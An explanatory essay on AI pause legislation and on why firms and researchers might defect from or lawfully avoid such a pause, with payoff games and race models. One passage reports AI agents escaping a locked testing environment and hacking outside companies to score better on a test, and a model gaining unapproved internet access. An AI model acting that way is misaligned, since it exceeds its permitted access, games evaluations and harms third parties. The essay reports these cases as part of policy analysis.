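# Why researchers and firms might break a legally mandated AI pause, and what could deter them

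## What is a legally mandated AI pause, and what would count as breaking it?

A legally mandated AI pause is a law that forbids specified kinds of AI development, here called restricted research, for a period. The proposals so far would leave much of the field unrestricted, including most everyday use of existing AI systems. As of December 2026, no country has such a law in force, but legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills, and a group of researchers has drafted an international agreement.

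The main argument for a pause is that it would give safeguards time to catch up with AI capabilities. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes capabilities as advancing faster than regulation and alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. It cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the length of software task an AI system can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. The most extreme concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work and that people might be unable to control. Opponents of a pause think it would mean losing the AI race. President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

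### Compute, algorithms and data

Developers train an AI model by having computers process a large body of data and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The model's capability depends on the amount of computing, the algorithms that turn computing into learning, and the data.

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest of these to write into law because officials can count it. A compute threshold is a legal limit on the number of operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) used to train a model. Such a limit is practical to check because training at the frontier takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

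But a limit on compute alone would weaken every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over two years. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters of chips, until even ordinary consumer computers could train dangerous models. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. A very different approach might need far less computing from the start.

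Better data also makes a model more capable for the same number of operations. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* groups better data with better model designs and training methods as progress that isn't limited by physical manufacturing and could come very fast once AI systems do the research themselves.

A law meant to stop AI progress, rather than just slow it, has to restrict research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues accept this, though they concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Such restrictions also expand the set of possible offenders from the few firms that can fill a giant data centre to anyone who can improve an algorithm.

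### Promise, pact or statute

A firm can pause on its own, it can agree with its rivals to pause together, or a legislature can order it to pause.

Voluntary pauses have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all AI labs to halt training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Several developers have since said that they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, took that position in January 2026, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly said in February that he would slow down if other countries did, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Anthropic thinks that pausing alone would do little except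 change which firm is in front.

The natural remedy is a pact between firms, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds as illegal per se, without that weighing, including agreements to limit output. A coordinated pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, since rival firms would be promising each other to hold back new products.

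A pact's legal risk depends on its design. Felstead analyzes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Labs that each decide for themselves whether to stop have made no agreement and face little legal risk, but labs that sign a formal pausing agreement risk per se condemnation. An arrangement in which each lab contracts separately with a shared auditor is easier to defend, though one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's products. A pact would need commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating to work, but a plaintiff would use those same features to prove that a conspiracy existed.

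A safety defence may not succeed. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. His argument also rests on an analogy that a judge could find weak. But the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages may be enough to keep a firm from signing, even if it would win in the end.

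A statute would remove most of the antitrust difficulty that a voluntary pact faces. If Congress required frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable models, to stop, each would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with competitors. This protection presumably covers only what the statute requires, so competitors who also agreed on release dates among themselves would again be subject to the Sherman Act. The state could also enforce the statute against a firm that broke it, whereas partners in a voluntary pact could hardly ask a court to enforce a contract that the court might find illegal.

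Felstead wrote in June 2026 that nothing suggested a law mandating an AI pause was imminent. A bill was introduced three months later, but it seems unlikely to become law soon.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the most advanced work short of it.

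The pause would begin at once and cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, as Stan reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, both about a factor of two below the threshold. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Because there is no fixed end date, a firm deciding whether to wait out the pause would have to guess how quickly an administration could, or would want to, staff the department. Afterwards, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that firms would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

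The ban applies to AI systems based on what they can do. According to Stan's account of the bill text, superintelligence means a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that sponsors Sanders and Casar published before the text, set a lower threshold. It covered systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so.

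Below superintelligence itself the ban extends to what the drafters call precursor characteristics, meaning traits that "could lead to" it. The bill lists six. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill writing in the magazine Reason, quotes the first, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The others include:

- hacking into computers;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
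- deceiving humans;
- modifying the system's own functions.

No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of these traits, and use inside a company counts as deployment. On a plain reading, a developer that stopped all training on the first day but kept a banned model's weights on a server would still be in breach, and so would an investor who continued to fund the model.

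Schlangen objects that the clause describes products already in use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the list. If the sponsors are right, the leading firms would be in breach from the start without having done anything new. Schlangen opposes the bill, but this point follows from the sponsors' own statements. A law that puts every large developer in breach leaves officials to choose whom to pursue, and a firm that stops training gets little credit for stopping. He also notes that the criminal penalties, of up to 20 years in prison, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer that trained a large model without bothering to check it for the listed traits might therefore commit a crime unintentionally.

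The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. If it has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has since talked of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI). He thinks this narrower bill might attract some Republicans. According to Schlangen, the existing bill mentions the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

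In March, Sanders had also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would halt the construction of new data centres, but not research, until Congress passes safeguards. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which would create new criminal offences and curb precursors to superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

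### The draft international agreement

A national law generally applies only within that country's borders. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They therefore drafted an agreement between countries. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that other countries could join.

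The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and sets no requirements for those below 10^22. The upper limit is a tenth of the one in the American bill and would have made it illegal to train either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B.

The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve half of that in practice. At that rate, 16 chips would take roughly two weeks to reach 10^22 operations, where training starts to require approval, and roughly four years to reach 10^24, where it is prohibited. An unmonitored group could therefore cross the first threshold fairly easily, but it would need years, or much better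 algorithms, to build anything in the prohibited range.

Better algorithms are the reason the draft restricts research too. It would prohibit work that advances toward superintelligence and work that endangers verification, presumably including ways of training large models on scattered ordinary computers. Developers could use only approved methods in the medium-sized runs that remain legal, and inspectors would treat a novel algorithm in such a run as evidence of restricted research. Scher and colleagues want to keep the prohibition narrow and explicitly allow application-specific AI such as self-driving cars, but they admit that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". That seems right, since a better way to train a driving model may well be a better way to train models in general.

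The halt they propose has no fixed end and could last decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solved alignment problems and strong controls on misuse. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

### Defection and lawful avoidance

Defection means continuing restricted research in violation of the law. A firm might defect openly, continuing to train and challenging the government to act, or it might run a covert project whose existence it hides from the authorities. Lawful avoidance means obeying the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. If the threshold is 10^25 operations, a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 is avoiding the law and one that continues to 1.1 × 10^25 is breaking it, though their models might be hard to tell apart. A developer can also avoid the law by moving the work to a country that has no pause.

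Whether an act breaks a pause depends on the legal text. Suppose a researcher uses a handful of chips to discover how to train a given model with a third of the computing. The pause in the American bill applies to systems of 10^25 operations or more, so on its face it does not cover her work, but the research restriction in the international draft is meant to prevent exactly that kind of discovery. A developer that stopped just short of the threshold could also be in violation, because the precursor clause makes it unlawful to possess a model of any size that turns out to be able to automate AI research. Relocating gets around a single country's statute, but not an international agreement that the new host country has also joined.

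Legislators can try to outlaw attempts to get around a pause. In their early summary, Sanders and Casar proposed punishing anyone who attempts to "violate or circumvent" the pause. Such wording would close some loopholes but lead to disputes about motive, because a firm that trains a smaller model than it had planned may be trying to get around the law or simply obeying it.

Established firms are the obvious candidates for large-scale violations because they have the chips. Most would be declared organisations subject to monitoring, so they would have to hide a lot of equipment and many employees. Academics and small groups cannot afford 10^25 operations, so a compute threshold would hardly affect them, but a ban on algorithmic research would make some of them possible violators. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such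 research.

Governments could also run secret projects, whether they stayed outside an agreement or signed it and cheated. They could face sanctions and pressure from other governments, but a statute written for companies would not bind them. These projects matter to firms and individual researchers because people whose work had become illegal could work for them and continue it under a government's protection.

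## Why might a firm carry on when the law tells everyone to stop?

A firm that obeys a pause can keep selling its existing models, but it gives up the next ones. How much it loses depends largely on whether its rivals stop too. A firm that continues while its rivals stop gains a lead it could hardly get any other way.

### What a defector would gain

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A firm that kept training through a one-year pause while the others stopped could therefore end up with a longer lead than any American developer normally has over another.

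A firm might also extend its lead by using a covert model internally to speed up work on the next one, without ever selling it. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid using a banned system internally, but outsiders are less likely to notice this than a product launch.

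A firm might also carry on to keep its investors' confidence. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, put the new money at $11 billion. At the end of November, revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, so investors were valuing the company at about 25 times its annual sales. That valuation makes sense only if sales keep growing fast. But annualized revenue had not moved for two months, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI's losses are also widening,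 according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it needs investors who believe in its next model.

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November. It sought a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion and planned to raise as much as $64.4 billion, plus $26 billion from cornerstone investors, who commit to buying before the sale (The Straits Times, *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation*, 2026). Its revenue now exceeds its computing costs, but it has also promised to spend about $800 billion according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (2026), or $441 billion according to the headline of Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The two totals presumably count different obligations. Most of the money is probably for computing capacity. If so, a pause would leave Anthropic paying for chips that it could use only to run existing models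 and do permitted research.

A pause might scare investors off altogether. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay against pausing, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably mean an AI winter, a long slump in the field. The one recent market test suggests otherwise. Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day Amodei announced that the company was delaying its next model (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). They had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before. But this was only one morning's trading, and Amodei had given a target date for resuming, so investors might react quite differently to a pause with no end date.

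A defector might also keep researchers who would leave a firm that had no frontier work for them.

Some reasons for carrying on have little to do with profit. Felstead notes that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) describes a related plan in case nobody manages to arrange a global pause. The most safety-minded companies would stop together for as long as their joint lead lasted and use the time for alignment research on very advanced models. They would then release a system just before less careful rivals caught up. On this view, a lead is worth having because it gives companies time to work on safety. A pause that bound every serious competitor would remove this reason for defecting, but one that bound only American firms would not. Amodei opposes a halt partly because he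 fears that authoritarian states will build AI first.

### Comply, avoid, hide or defy

Complying with a pause doesn't have to mean laying people off. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company that pauses should move its researchers to alignment and product work. A firm with many paying customers can do this more easily than a start-up whose only asset is the model it hopes to build.

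A firm could get some of the benefits of defection without breaking the law, for instance by moving abroad. It could quickly copy a model's weights to another country, but it couldn't move its data centres, and its employees might not want to go. The American bill's bans on funding and deployment would presumably also stop a firm that kept training abroad from selling the result to Americans or raising money from them. That would defeat much of the purpose of moving for a company listed on Nasdaq, but a small research group with a foreign backer would lose far less.

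One reason to doubt that a national pause would work is that the research could move abroad. Some advocates see a national pause as a stop-gap until governments agree on something stronger. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, replies that a global pause is highly unlikely, and asks whether a national pause that never became global would be worse than no pause. If the research moved abroad, the countries that paused would lose both the research and the ability to inspect it.

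A firm could also relabel its work. Alignment research often requires capable models, and Alexander's plan involves doing it on systems close to superintelligence, so a firm could call much of its frontier development alignment research and partly believe it. An exemption for defence work would encourage similar relabelling. A rule's effect depends heavily on its definitions, as Anthropic's new internal rule shows. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Because the rule is voluntary, Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research is about capabilities. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would give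 every firm a reason to interpret both terms narrowly.

The simplest way to avoid the pause is to stay under the computing threshold, which gets easier as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a run just below 10^25 operations would after two years produce a model as good as one that needed nearly 9 × 10^25 at the start. A firm that never broke the limit would therefore reach the same capability later, provided that research on algorithms remained legal. If the statute counted only training, the firm might also use more computing on a model afterwards, for example by letting it reason for longer before answering.

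A firm that secretly broke the pause would keep its technical lead and could use stronger models privately, but this would do little for investor confidence, because the firm couldn't tell investors about it. A listed company would also risk a securities fraud case for hiding a crime from its shareholders. The firm would have trouble using its lead after the pause, too. If it released a model two generations ahead of everyone else's a month after the pause ended, officials would ask when it had trained the model.

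The government would certainly notice open defiance, so the firm would be betting that it wouldn't be punished. It could continue training while it challenged the law in court and lobbied for repeal. The government might be reluctant to shut down a leading developer, because doing so could hurt millions of savers. Roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on AI, and a record third of the country's wealth is in those shares, according to Axios. Several firms defying the law together would also be harder to punish than one. But executives might still hesitate, because the American bill includes prison sentences, which they could not pass on to shareholders.

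Lawful avoidance seems the most tempting of these for a large firm, because it offers part of the gain at little risk. Secret defection seems least attractive to a listed company with thousands of employees, and more plausible for a private firm or a small group.

### A game between two firms

A simple game shows how a firm's choice can depend on what its rival does. Suppose two firms each either comply with the pause or defect. If both comply, each gets 10 points. If both defect, each gets 4, because they are back in an expensive and dangerous race. If only one defects, it gets 12 and the other gets 0. The state subtracts an expected penalty, F, from any firm that defects, which is the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. The points are arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values.

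| One firm's payoff | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | 10 | 0 |
| It defects | 12 − F | 4 − F |

If its rival complies, a firm does better by defecting when 12 − F is more than 10, which means F is below 2. If its rival defects, the firm does better by defecting when 4 − F is more than 0, which means F is below 4.

So when F is below 2, a firm does better by defecting whatever its rival does. Both firms defect and get 4 − F each, when they could have had 10 each by complying, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When F is above 4, a firm does better by complying whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to trust its rival.

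When the penalty F is between 2 and 4, the firms are in an assurance game. Each wants to comply if the other complies and to defect if the other defects, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If a firm thinks its rival will comply with probability p, it expects 10p from complying and 8p + 4 − F from defecting. Complying is better when p is greater than 2 − F/2. The firm therefore has to be more than 75% sure that its rival will comply when F is 2.5, more than 50% sure when F is 3, and more than 25% sure when F is 3.5. In this range, a somewhat larger penalty can substitute for somewhat better information about the rival, and vice versa.

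The more rivals a firm has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will comply. Suppose one defector is enough to leave everyone else behind, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of complying. The chance that all of them comply is about 66% with four rivals and 43% with eight. With F at 3, a firm would comply if it had four rivals and defect if it had eight, even though it considers each rival just as likely to comply.

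How much a firm gains by defecting alone also matters. If a lone defector gets 15 instead of 12 because its stronger models speed up its research, a firm with a compliant rival will comply only if F exceeds 5. With F between 4 and 5, a firm would comply only if its rival defected. In that range, trusting a rival to comply makes a firm more likely to defect, because breaking the pause is most profitable when everyone else obeys it.

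### What race models add

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that help developers cooperate. Four match the payoffs in the game. Cooperation is easier when developers share a large upside (the 10 for mutual compliance) and a large downside (the low payoff of 4 when both defect), when a lone defector gains little (low advantage), and when a lone complier loses little (low exposure). The fifth condition is trust, represented by p.

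Exposure is worth attention because if a lone complier got 2 instead of 0, the assurance range would vanish and any F above 2 would make both firms comply. Askell and colleagues also think developers may misjudge the game. They may care too much about beating rivals and too little about how well they do in absolute terms, or believe their interests conflict more than they do. A firm making those mistakes could defect even when its own payoffs favoured complying.

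In practice a firm can also choose how careful to be and may know how far ahead it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is its enmity towards the others. If e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. The paper finds the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

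When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is small. The second team could overtake by taking fewer precautions, so the leader reduces its own until overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the second team.

Knowing about teams' capabilities makes disaster more likely. For two teams with enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The chance is 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. When all capabilities are public, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%, while halving the enmity between two teams lowers it to 23%. When enmity and the maximum capability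 are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but ignorance is never worse than either.

The model does not include laws, and it treats the race as a single winner-take-all contest, so its percentages are not forecasts. But stopping for a pause resembles choosing a very high s, and the model suggests that firms will find this hardest when they are close together in the race, as American developers are now.

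This complicates enforcement, because a firm in the assurance game needs to know whether its rival has stopped, but in the race model, learning how capable the rival is can make the firm more reckless. An inspector could, in principle, confirm that the rival isn't using its chips for training and keep secret how good the rival's last model was. But secrecy can get in the way of building trust, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

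### The slowdowns of 2026

The firms' offers to slow down if others did fit the assurance game well, and so does a petition from their staff. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which urges Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios reports that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

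Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down on its own. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training. Parekh's *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused again by late September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates this second pause from September 20 to October 1 and explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and alignment.

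These decisions show that the payoff of 0 for a lone complier is too pessimistic for a short stop. A firm that stops for a few weeks loses part of its lead but gains better security, fewer embarrassing accidents and perhaps a better reputation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that job candidates often choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals become interested in the practice once they hear about it. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or chunks of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part, saying that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

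The slowdowns are weaker evidence about how firms would behave in a long mandatory pause, because each firm chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

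Irving would use a unilateral pause to test rivals' intentions. A company would stop its frontier training, define the pause in whatever way suited its own teams, and resume if nobody followed. It would then risk a delay of weeks rather than losing the race. He thinks Alexander's case against stopping alone applies only to a pause that continues no matter what rivals do. But he concedes that getting companies to accept a conditional pause is not strictly easier than getting them to accept a simple one. Someone has to decide whether rivals are really following, and companies don't usually act on such ambiguous evidence. A statute with inspections would give them clearer evidence.

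### Might the leaders welcome a pause?

Arguably, the biggest firms would welcome a legal pause. They do much of their spending on new models to keep up with one another, and a law that stopped everyone would let them spend less. They could keep selling existing models without worrying that a rival would release a better one next month. This might especially appeal to OpenAI, whose losses are widening.

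Some critics suspect that the firms' proposals for a slowdown serve their commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that it was preparing to sell shares after two profitable quarters. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Some of the coordination he wants would need government support because of antitrust law, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf does not oppose restraint, but he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He thinks that regulation can change what the market rewards and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, a theme shared by Just Security's *The Myth of Inevitability*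 (2026).

Self-interest of this sort would make a pause easier to enforce. If mutual compliance is worth 13 to a leading firm and defecting alone is worth 12, the firm will comply if its rival does, even when F is zero. Anthropic's offer to stop if others verifiably do would, if sincere, imply that it prefers mutual compliance to defecting alone.

But the commercial case for welcoming a pause has limits. Anthropic would still have to meet its spending commitments, and investors who paid for rapid growth would still expect it. The leaders would also lose their advantage over time, because a compute threshold limits how far they can go while firms below it keep improving until they catch up. Chinese developers would have no reason to wait if the pause bound only Americans.

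A true freeze would also be worth less to the firms behind than to the leader. Suppose mutual compliance is worth 13 to the leader but only 6 to a laggard, which would be stuck in second place, and the other payoffs stay the same. With F at 5, the leader complies whatever the laggard does. The laggard gets 6 if it complies too and 7 if it defects, so it defects.

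## Why might an individual researcher carry on?

A firm needs researchers to break a pause, and some of them could carry on on their own. A researcher has her own salary, shares, reputation and opinions, so her reasons for continuing may differ from her employer's. If the work is a crime, she could also go to prison for it.

### How many people could do the work

Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 listed contributors across six leading models, ranging from 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Some firms, including Anthropic and xAI, don't publish enough detail to count, so Scher and colleagues estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total. Far fewer may be essential. David Luan, head of an Amazon research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Looser definitions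 give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main hardware companies, and up to tens of millions know at least the basics of AI.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the total number of researchers, because few people have the skills to advance the frontier. The number is probably growing. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had about 26,000 employees on LinkedIn, according to a count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. But that count includes people in sales, law and other jobs with little connection to research.

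Company staff know the most about current methods, but they work where inspectors would look first. Academics have less computing power and depend on grants and publications, which a government can cut off. Independent researchers don't need grants or publications, but they have to find their own money. Scher expects rogue academics and poorly funded researchers to progress slowly, or through an entirely new approach to AI, if they progress at all.

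Researchers wouldn't always need much equipment. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Eight is half the number that the draft international agreement would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a researcher with eight chips can't easily find out which ones will fail.

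Team size will also matter less as AI takes over more of the research. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that limits on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could automate AI research. One person with a good enough model could then do a team's work without recruiting anyone who might reveal it.

### Pay and equity

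OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 people in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported in Fortune (2026). This pay equaled 46.2% of the company's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 tech companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Calcalist reports that some research and engineering staff also received one-time bonuses of several million dollars.

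Equity pay makes a pause costly to employees because share prices depend on what investors expect the company to earn. If a pause lowers those expectations, pay that employees have already received loses value. Stock options, which let an employee buy shares at a fixed price, can lose value even faster. An option to buy at $80 is worth $20 if exercised when the share price is $100, but nothing if the price falls to $80.

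The link between equity and restricted research is unusually direct at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's October filing for its share sale presents "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of its business plan. He also reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Its employees therefore own shares whose price depends partly on work that a pause would probably forbid. OpenAI's staff may be more exposed in another way, because the company will probably not list its shares until 2027, as Parekh notes. A pause before then could cut the value of their holdings before they could sell on a public market.

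Equity gives an employee little reason to break the law alone. Suppose she holds $6 million in OpenAI shares, equal to four years of the average grant. If a pause cuts the share price by 40%, she loses $2.4 million whether or not she complies. Even if her secret work alone then raised the company's reduced value by 0.1%, or hundreds of millions of dollars, she would gain only about $3,600. But she has a strong interest in the whole firm carrying on, so she might press managers to look for loopholes, lobby for repeal, or keep quiet if she learns the firm is cheating.

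A foreign laboratory or a covert project could tempt a researcher more directly, by paying her cash for what she knows. It would only have to offer more than she could earn from permitted work, which might pay much less than she earned before the pause.

Some researchers might be forced to leave the country. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Those on H-1B work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. If a pause caused layoffs, some of these researchers might end up in a country without a pause, even if they had been willing to comply with the American one.

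### Credit, skills and curiosity

There is much less evidence about these motives than about pay. Scientists get credit for publishing first, so a researcher who is close to a result when a pause begins might finish it rather than lose to someone abroad. But publishing restricted research would amount to a confession, and the draft agreement would forbid publishing it as well as doing it. The researcher could finish in secret and publish when the pause ended, but the agreement might last decades, which could mean waiting for the rest of her career. This motive is probably stronger among academics, who depend on papers with their names on them, than among company researchers, who may each be one of several hundred contributors to a model.

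Researchers might also worry about getting out of practice. This wouldn't matter much if everyone stopped, because someone who returned after two years would find the methods roughly where she had left them, but if research continued abroad or in secret, she would return to find she had fallen behind. A researcher who expects others to defect has a reason to keep working, much as a firm does. However, someone who expects AI to take over her job within two years might see a two-year pause as using up the rest of her career, or she might be grateful that it delayed her replacement.

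Curiosity is harder for a law to deter, because satisfying it doesn't require an audience, a salary or a product. A researcher who just wants to know whether an idea works can try it on a few chips and tell nobody. Fines on companies wouldn't affect her, although the threat of prison might. But researchers sometimes stop despite their curiosity. The LessWrong proposal was inspired by biologists who pioneered work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, and then voluntarily halted it. Permitted AI research could also satisfy some people's curiosity.

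### Belief in the work

A researcher might continue because she thinks the pause is wrong. If she expects AI to cure major diseases, she may believe that each year of delay means more deaths. One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) but opposes stopping, and promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". This was a political promise rather than a threat to break the law, but it suggests that some people who accept a pause at first might turn against it if it dragged on, which is a problem for a law with no fixed end date.

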